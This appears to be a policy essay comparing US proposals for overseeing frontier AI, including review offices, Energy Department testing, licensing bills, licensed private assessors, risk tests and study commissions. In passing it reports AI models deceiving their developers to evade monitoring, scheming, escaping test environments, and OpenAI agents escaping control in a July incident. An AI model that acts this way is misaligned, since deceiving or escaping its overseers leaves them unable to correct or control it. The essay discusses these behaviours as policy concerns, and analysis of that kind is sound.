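
Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, sponsored the 2024 bill with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The office would have been part of the Commerce Department, led by a new Under Secretary with national security experience who was confirmed by the Senate. The bill would have authorized $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for experts.

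The review would have worked as follows:

1. The office designs an evaluation of whether a model makes it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The baseline is what a person could do without a frontier model.
2. The developer runs the evaluation and sends in the results, along with written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The Under Secretary may open a review, which must end within 90 days, and can demand more material.
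4. If the safeguards are inadequate and the risk to national security remains, the Under Secretary may prohibit the release but must explain the decision.
5. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a limit of 90 days.

This is technically a veto rather than a license, because a developer could legally release a model without approval unless the release was prohibited. The bill does not say that a developer must wait for a review to finish, though the Secretary could set timelines by regulation. The office would also rely heavily on tests that developers ran themselves. The bill bars the office from requiring tests for anything other than weapons and cyber risks, so a model that might escape human control would pass if it posed neither.

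The bill had no chance to advance. The senators introduced it on December 19, 2024, and that Congress ended 15 days later.

#### Testing by the Energy Department

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers a much wider range of dangers. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior," in which a model deceives its designers or operators. The list also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program to test models for these dangers. Expert teams would attack a model's safeguards as a sophisticated criminal might, and some of the testing would be classified.

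Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asks for. A company that did not comply could not release its model, even as a free download. Fines would start at $1 million a day, with no upper limit. But if a developer complied, the department could not refuse its model on safety grounds. It would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and the developer could still release the model.

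Reason (2025) wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval," but the bill has no approval step. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on an individual's blog, correctly notes that the bill gives the department no power of regulatory oversight. It still calls the duty to provide information, with its penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. It adds that the bill contains no new funding.

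Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the Secretary of Energy would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards, licensing requirements and possibly a new agency. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill mentions nationalization as one. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In effect, the two senators replaced the license in their 2023 framework with a period of compulsory testing, after which Congress could decide on a license with better evidence.

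This approach has a practical advantage, since nobody yet knows which test results should lead to a refusal. But officials could discover a serious danger during those years and have no power under the bill to stop the release. Biometric Update also notes that the bill has no permanent system for reporting incidents, and that better training methods could produce dangerous models below its computing threshold. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but both chambers would have to approve it by joint resolution.

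The Senate had not voted on the bill by September 2026, when Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would take no action on AI before the election, Solender reports. A broader bill from Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes an Energy Department program with the same name and the same duty to take part, according to a summary from her office, so the idea may return even without its original sponsors.

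#### The Sanders–Casar bill

Only the Sanders–Casar bill would create a full licensing system. It would permanently ban superintelligence and halt work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, developers and sellers of such systems would need a charter from the department to operate, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would therefore cover the period before release, when the July incident happened, which a license for release alone would miss.

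The department would have wide discretion. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that its secretary could change the definition of advanced AI as the technology develops, and that companies would have to open their data centers to inspection. Roll Call describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the ability to deceive humans. Current models have already deceived people in tests, so the ban, read literally, could cover products now on sale. According to Stan, the sponsors' summary treats self-modification, another of these characteristics, as a warning sign, which is a milder reading.

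Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Some campaigners who share these fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach." After the November election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence on the new majority's first day. Wilkins doubted that moderate Democrats would support the bill.

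### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

A commission with strong powers could start without requiring licenses. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, outlined one in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, published on September 11, 2026. Sunstein (2026) says the country needs the body "now" but calls the details preliminary and tentative.

The commission would have five members, one of them the chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single head. Sunstein would prefer it to be independent of the president but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow this. Congress might require a report on AI's dangers within 90 days of the commission's creation, perhaps in classified and public versions. The commission would also have these powers:

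- It could investigate, and require AI companies to make regular disclosures and reports.
- It could write binding rules under the ordinary procedure for federal agencies, which lets companies challenge them in court.
- It could impose civil penalties, also subject to review by the courts.
- It could issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

The emergency power is the closest equivalent to a license. Sunstein's commission would have explicit authority to act in a case like the one involving the two Anthropic models in June, and a court could probably review its actions. The commission would still have to learn of the danger in time, probably from the company's own reports.

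Sunstein also suggests that the commission might generally have to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules. This is standard for many federal rules, but it is difficult when the harm is enormous and nobody knows how likely it is. Suppose a rule would delay a model at a cost of $1 billion and prevent a possible loss of $10 trillion. If the chance of the loss is 1 in 1,000, the rule's average benefit is $10 billion, well above its cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the benefit is only $100 million, and the rule fails the test. Experts could defend either estimate, so the result would depend mostly on which one the commission used. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein rejected precaution as a general principle, since rules create risks of their own, but he allowed special caution about catastrophes, an exception that a statute could also make.

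Sunstein suggests that the commission "might have licensing authority" and that AI companies might have to pay for it, but he adds "This is not clear" to each suggestion. His outline therefore supports a strong regulator without settling whether it should be able to refuse a model in advance. Without licensing authority, the commission would resemble the Environmental Protection Agency more than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both of which he names as precedents.

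Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for an independent agency, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In September he asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards," which would partly answer the objection about foreign competition. But the nuclear commission has lost some of its independence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes how executive orders in 2025 let the White House budget office oversee the commission's rules and required it to set shorter deadlines for licensing reactors.

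## The case for a safety office or board inside an existing department

Bills from several members of Congress would create an office or board to oversee frontier models within an existing department, usually the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. The office or board would sit under the department's secretary. Supporters argue that a department can start sooner than a new agency and already has some of the right staff. They also expect some Republicans who would reject a new agency to vote for an office.

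### Speed, staff and votes

A new agency takes a long time to set up. President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau took up its powers a year later and could not use all of them until it got a director in January 2012. A department already has a payroll, lawyers who know how to write regulations and a secretary who can sign them. The House Science Committee's 2026 substitute text for H.R. 9363 gave the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Trahan argues from urgency in a statement carried by Capitol Releases: "Congress needs to act before the next major incident."

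The argument that an existing department already has the staff is weaker. CAISI has tested models and has working agreements with several developers, and no other civilian government office has comparable experience. But CAISI is small, so a safety office built on it would still have to hire most of its people.

The argument about votes depends on the Senate. Democrats will have 56 votes there from January, so a bill that all of them support will still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. The main House bill of this kind has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill, which would create a new department, came from a Democrat and an independent. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has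 said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But sponsoring a bill requires little of a legislator, and neither chamber has voted on the House bill.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

That House bill is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that they turned the draft's frontier provisions into a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy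 and Commerce Committee.

The bill puts most of the work on a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It sorts companies into three groups, and each group has all the duties of the one before it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
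- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period.

The published bill misprints the computing threshold as "10✖26," which would be 260 calculations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the correct figure.

The money thresholds leave a gap. A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that sells nothing would stay in the lowest group even if it spent $20 billion, unless an affiliated company had the revenue. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them to close such gaps, although better training methods may soon produce dangerous models with less computing power.

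### What companies would have to do

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model no later than its release. The report would describe the model's intended uses, the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk, and how far outsiders took part in the assessment. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon with information that was not public, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

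Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The definition covers stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's July incident would almost certainly have counted as a loss of control. The duty applies to internal use too, so it would not have mattered that OpenAI had not released the agents.

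Large developers would also have to write, publish and obey a safety framework explaining how they measure dangerous capabilities, protect model weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill's enactment to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks. This partly meets the demand for government standards in the letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September. Officials would decide what a framework must address, but each company would still choose its own risk thresholds.

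An outside auditor would check every year whether each large developer had followed its framework. The auditor and the company could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Large developers would also register with the Under Secretary each year and disclose their main owners. Every three months, they would normally send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

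### Licensed private assessors

A company could pass this kind of audit by setting low standards in its framework and meeting them. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government, which would judge whether the company's framework, management and safeguards are adequate.

The idea goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI and would write rules too slowly. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they wanted, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would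 only have to check whether they achieved the outcomes. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified their models. The FRONTIER Act does not offer developers legal protection in exchange for certification.

Under the FRONTIER Act, verification would work as follows:

1. An organization that wants a license sends the Under Secretary a plan with the tests and methods it would use. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
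2. Each very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report lists any failures and recommends corrections.
4. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether this is enough.
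5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If an IVO changed its assessment of a company's safeguards, for example because a model had gained an unexpected ability, it would have seven days to file an extra report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

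The main doubt about this system is that the company chooses and pays its assessor. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned large consulting fees from it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts before Enron collapsed in 2001. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a different arrangement. Under the ordinary system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

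The bill relies on the license and requires none of the changes that the researchers made together in Gujarat. IVOs would have to disclose their funding, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or verified models whose safeguards proved inadequate. An IVO could keep its license if it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

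These protections may be too weak for such a small market. Probably fewer than a dozen companies worldwide meet the $10 billion spending threshold, so an IVO might depend on one or two clients for most of its income. A lenient IVO would also attract clients from a strict one. The Under Secretary could address some of these problems in the conflict-of-interest rules, for example by requiring companies to change assessors every few years.

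Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from liability for a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would verify a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the bill protects even a grossly careless IVO.

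It is also unclear whether anyone knows how to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a similar plan by OpenAI and found that its most important requirements, including outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist." The FRONTIER Act requires each IVO to propose its own methods and keep them up to date. This may encourage IVOs to develop new methods, but the Under Secretary would need enough expertise to judge the proposals.

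Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, was more optimistic. In another statement on Capitol Releases, Purser said the bill's "strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence," but still wanted improvements to the text.

The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have up to a year from the first license to hire an IVO. Even if the first license came on the day the rules were ready, companies' first deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law. If no qualified organization applied, the duty to hire one would never begin.

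### Penalties and emergency orders

Companies that broke the reporting, audit or verification rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. The US attorney general could sue to collect the fines and ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general could do the same if they had signed up to receive the reports.

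The Secretary of Commerce would have a much stronger power. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The bill sets out two kinds of order:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
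- A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

A company would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have the burden of showing adequate evidence. The company could not go to court before a final order, except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken provisional order could keep a model off the market for weeks. Violating an order would bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's output, which would stop a company from copying the dangerous abilities into a new product.

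Under such a law, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have been illegal if a court thought the administration had imposed them for that reason.

### An office in one line

The July text does very little to create the office that would carry out its provisions. Its list of definitions requires the Secretary of Commerce to appoint the Under Secretary, but no other clause establishes an office. The bill authorizes no money and gives the Under Secretary no special power to pay technical experts more than the usual government salary. The only fees it allows must go toward the cost of registering companies.

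The June draft was more practical. It would have established CAISI by law inside the Commerce Department, under a director appointed by the Secretary, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for three years and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

This undermines two of the arguments for using a department. The Under Secretary would have no guaranteed claim on CAISI's staff, and would have to write three sets of regulations in 180 days while still hiring the people to write them. Congress could provide money in a separate spending bill, and the Secretary could move employees from elsewhere in Commerce, but a Secretary who disliked the law could leave the office with almost no staff.

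On November 19 Trahan proposed revisions that would correct part of this by creating an Office of AI Security, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Senators could question a nominee about AI before the appointment, but confirmation often takes months, which would reduce the speed that is supposed to be an advantage of using an existing department.

The revisions would also add corrective orders, which would let the office require a company to fix a problem while its model stayed in use. Suppose an IVO found that a company's model weights were poorly protected. Under the July text, the IVO would recommend better security and the company would have to reply, but the bill itself would not require the company to follow the recommendation. The Under Secretary might require corrections by regulation, but the only express power to order a change directly is the Secretary's emergency power,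 and poor security may not amount to an imminent catastrophe.

### The risk test

IVOs would judge companies by whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A company would meet this standard if its safeguards were good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, contained the same test.

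One way to apply the test is to multiply the harm by its probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million:

$1,000,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $100,000,000

A very large developer has by definition earned more than $5 billion in three years, so it could easily claim that its main model would bring benefits worth more than $100 million, and the model would pass. If the claimed benefits were $10 billion, the model would pass even with an almost 1 in 100 chance of the same trillion-dollar catastrophe, a risk few people would knowingly accept from a single product.

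A model could still fail the test if the danger were great enough. Cutler and Summers put the harm from Covid-19 at about $16 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of harm on that scale would be an expected loss of $16 billion, so a model with $10 billion in benefits would fail. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion, and the model would pass. As with the cost-benefit test that Sunstein suggests, the result would depend heavily on who estimated the probability. Here that would be the IVO, and a company could look for one whose estimates were usually low.

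A more basic problem is that the test compares total benefits with total risk. If a $5 million safeguard would halve the risk from the earlier model with an expected loss of $100 million, it would prevent $50 million in expected harm, ten times its cost. But the model passes without the safeguard, so under this test the IVO has no reason to call its absence a failure. American courts have a better rule for judging carelessness. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are at fault if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under Hand's rule, the company would need the safeguard.

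The test also applies to each model separately. If companies released 50 models a year, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, every model could pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 200 each year and about 1 in 20 over a decade.

A rule that allowed no risk would be worse, since it would prohibit every frontier model, including ones that might speed up medical research. The bill also does not require converting everything into dollars. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, and could use them to make companies adopt safeguards that cost little compared with the risk they remove. The requirements could also specify whose benefits count, which the definition leaves open. A company's profits are easy to estimate, but they are a poor measure of what the public gains in return for bearing the risk.

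### Senator Warner's two boards

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants a board instead of a single official. His *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, S. 5061, came out on July 21, two days before the FRONTIER Act. It would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST within 90 days. Five officials would each supply at least one member: the director of NIST, the Secretary of Commerce, the Treasury Secretary, and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, including specialists in testing AI models and technical experts with and without ties to AI companies. The bill does not set the total number of seats.

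Members would serve for up to three years, with one possible reappointment, and would elect a chair for a single term of up to two years. They would have to publicly disclose their relevant jobs and financial interests. They could not take part in a discussion or vote from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit," and the board would have to remove anyone who broke the conflict rules. These rules work better for decisions about one company than for general advice. A developer's employee might be able to help write lenient guidance for the whole industry, because the benefit to the employer would be hard to separate from the benefit to other companies.

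The Risk Board would have little power. It would develop a process for identifying dangerous capabilities and recommend good practice on matters such as cybersecurity and the risk from a company's own employees, but nobody would have to follow its recommendations.

Under the July bill, other agencies would administer most of the binding duties. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to it, including its weights. The NSA could test the model and offer voluntary security guidance, but it could not block the release. It would also run a secure test site where companies that operate power grids, hospitals and other critical services could find out how a new model might affect their systems. A developer that withheld access would first get seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access, and would otherwise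 face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. Developers would also have to enter their models in a NIST registry before release, but reporting accidents would be voluntary.

Warner's definition of a frontier model covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It has no computing threshold, so it would cover dangerous models that are cheap to train, which the FRONTIER Act would miss. But a developer might not know whether its model was covered until the Risk Board had decided what counts as a high level of performance.

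In September Warner proposed a stronger version, which met an objection in the Senate. It would create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and require access 45 days before release. The longer period would help because testers often need time to learn how to draw out a model's abilities, and 21 days leaves little room to repeat a test after the company has changed its safeguards. The larger change is that companies would have to obey the board's standards, whereas they could have ignored the July board's advice without penalty.

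### Two outlines for the next Congress

Two other plans do not yet have legislative text. On November 19, the day of Trahan's revisions, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in outlining their SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence. Warner's separate SAFE AI Act concerns AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

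The House version would require developers of frontier models to have safety frameworks and report incidents. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs' office, also lists civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The bill closely resembles the FRONTIER Act, so the sponsors could probably combine the two if they settled their differences over state law. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the wording.

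Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on October 7. In *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the committee's Democrats present it as a basis for laws and executive action. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, with closer review of those that have dangerous abilities or can improve themselves. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards.

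A committee aide told Roll Call that government experts might run tests involving biological or nuclear weapons, which require national security expertise. The aide said outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division is sensible because much of the research on deception takes place outside government.

| Proposal | Body and who runs it | Main powers |
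|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, chosen by the Secretary | Minimum rules for safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports, licenses for IVOs; emergency orders by the Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, November 19 revisions | Office of AI Security, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Adds corrective orders |
| Warner's July bill | AI Risk Board in NIST, with members from five federal officials plus outside experts | Advice only from the board; NSA access 21 days before release |
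| Warner's September bill | AI Safety Board | Enforceable standards; access 45 days before release |
| SAFE AI Act outline | No office named in the sponsors' announcement | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties, emergency authority |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with government and outside testers | Safety standards, continuous testing, audits, incident reports; penalties undecided |

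Cantwell could become chair of the Commerce Committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and any bill placing the new office in the Commerce Department would probably have to pass through that committee. Earlier in 2026 Cantwell co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have put CAISI into law and had it write voluntary testing standards. The October framework would make NIST's standards compulsory, a major change for an institute that has always depended on companies' cooperation. Engineers may share less with NIST if their answers could lead to a fine. Cantwell could reduce this problem by leaving enforcement to a separate office, but the framework does not yet specify who would enforce the standards or how.

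## The case for a temporary commission to study the question first

Supporters of a temporary commission think Congress is not ready to choose between a licensing regulator and an office in the Commerce Department, because its members know too little about the technology and disagree too much about what to do. A short inquiry by experts and politicians could inform members and produce a plan that both parties might accept.

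The argument about expertise was stronger in 2023. Since then the Senate has held a series of forums with AI experts, and a House task force has studied the subject for most of a year. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called it "serious, sober and substantive" (Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, 2024). But Congress still has no permanent technical advisers like those at its Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants to revive that office (Giella, 2026).

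Consensus on AI regulation was "elusive" in September, according to the subheading of Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and President Trump still opposed regulation. The parties are also divided internally. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill in June, a group of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Unions and civil liberties groups opposed the draft because it would have displaced state laws. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, favored displacing state laws but planned to get his AI legislation from another committee.

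Both sides of that dispute already understood what the draft would do to state laws, so more facts would not settle it. A commission could still help by working out a compromise away from the daily business of Congress. Its members could then defend the compromise to their own parties.

### Zoë Baird's proposal

Zoë Baird, who advised the Commerce Secretary on technology in the Biden administration, proposed a temporary commission on October 23, 2026, in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. Baird argues that industries rarely ask to be regulated, so AI developers' warnings should end the debate about whether the government needs to act. The commission would work out what the government should do and how it should organize itself to do it.

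Its members would include the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. Baird does not say how many members there would be or who would choose them. They would have six months to make an initial report on four questions:

1. What should the federal government's role be, and which abilities does it already have or urgently need? The commission would say how quickly the government could build what is missing, and what emergency action it could take in the meantime.
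2. What are the responsibilities of the companies that develop AI and of those that deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should developers, government agencies and American allies share information, so that regulators learn of a risk before it causes harm?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent? Baird wants agreements with China, which has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

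To supervise companies during those six months, Baird wants Congress or the administration to act "right away" to require independent reviewers embedded in the companies and a government safety review. She does not say whether the reviewers could delay a release.

### Committees of legislators

Several members of Congress instead want a select committee, which a chamber sets up for one subject. Its members are sitting legislators, who can write a bill, vote for it and persuade colleagues to do the same, whereas the outside members of an expert commission can only recommend legislation. However, the outsiders may know far more about AI, and they don't have to worry about reelection.

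A commission with legal powers normally needs a statute, which the president can veto. Without the president's signature, the House or Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, and the two chambers can create a joint committee together. House Democrats could create a select committee in January with a simple majority. Senate Democrats would probably need some Republican help, because senators can prolong debate on a resolution as they can on a bill.

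Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders in September for a bipartisan select committee that would begin work with the new Congress. The committee would have subpoena power and be required to recommend legislation, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). It would cover subjects from national security to jobs, children, elections and energy. Gallego wrote that Congress "does not need to resolve every disagreement among experts" before responding. By the end of that month, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had also called for a select committee, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

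In his November letter, Senator John Hickenlooper paired the select committee with a "day-one plan" for regulation that would support outside evaluation of models and reduce cyber and biological risks. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human direction. Van Hollen replied by proposing a bipartisan joint House-Senate committee that would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation.

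In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a research group close to the Democratic Party, focuses more narrowly on the danger from AI systems that carry out AI research and development. Baird is a senior fellow at the center, so its staff have backed both an expert commission and a committee of legislators. The commission could advise the committee as it drafts legislation.

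Lieu already leads a group of legislators studying the question, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which rejected the June draft. Despite its name, the commission belongs to the House Democrats and has no Republicans or outside experts as members. Lieu told Roll Call that it would give Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026. This would be quicker than starting a new inquiry, but a one-party plan cannot provide the bipartisan agreement that a bill needs in the Senate.

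Some Republicans have also favored a select committee. Obernolte, who chaired the House task force, was pressing for one in the House in February 2025, according to Axios (2025).

### The objections of committee chairs

The chairs of existing committees usually resist select committees, which duplicate their hearings and may take over bills that their staff have spent years preparing. In 2007 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said such committees were "as useful and relevant as feathers on a fish." Pelosi gave the new committee no power to approve bills, and Republicans closed it when they took control of the House in 2011.

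A select committee that cannot approve bills can still help get one passed if the chairs of the committees with that power cooperate. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party could not approve bills, but in March 2024 its two leaders introduced one to force the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Energy and Commerce approved it 50–0 two days later, and President Biden signed a revised version in April. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had supported it after the House gave the owner more time to sell. An AI committee would probably need similar help from Cantwell, who may soon chair Commerce again.

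For now, the incoming Senate chairs have the advantage. Lee (2026) reports in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* that Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader on December 1, and that Van Hollen received 12 votes. A spokesperson had told Giella that Schumer had worked with the incoming chairs for months on an AI agenda so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. A new committee would first have to hire staff and divide the subject with the other committees. Schumer could still create one, but his plan does not depend on it.

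### The National AI Commission Act

Congress has considered an expert commission before. In June 2023 Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the National AI Commission Act with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a matching bill in the Senate. Democrats and Republicans would each have chosen ten of the commission's 20 members, who would have come from computer science, civil society, industry, labor and government. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2023), the commission would have written three reports over two years, beginning with how well existing agencies could oversee AI.

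The House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A two-year commission that started in the summer of 2023 would have finished in the summer of 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents escaped. Congress passed no frontier-model law in the meantime, so not creating the commission saved no time.

### What past commissions achieved

Baird's main precedents come from national security. The record of earlier bodies, including two that studied AI inside Congress, is mixed:

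| Body | Members | Time to main report | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | 10, five from each party | 20 months | A new head of intelligence and a counterterrorism center in 2004; further measures in 2007 |
| National Security Commission on AI | 15, mostly from technology companies, research and government | About two and a half years | Parts of several annual defense acts |
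| Senate AI forums | Senators and invited experts | 11 months | No frontier-model law |
| House AI task force | 24 representatives | 10 months | No frontier-model law |

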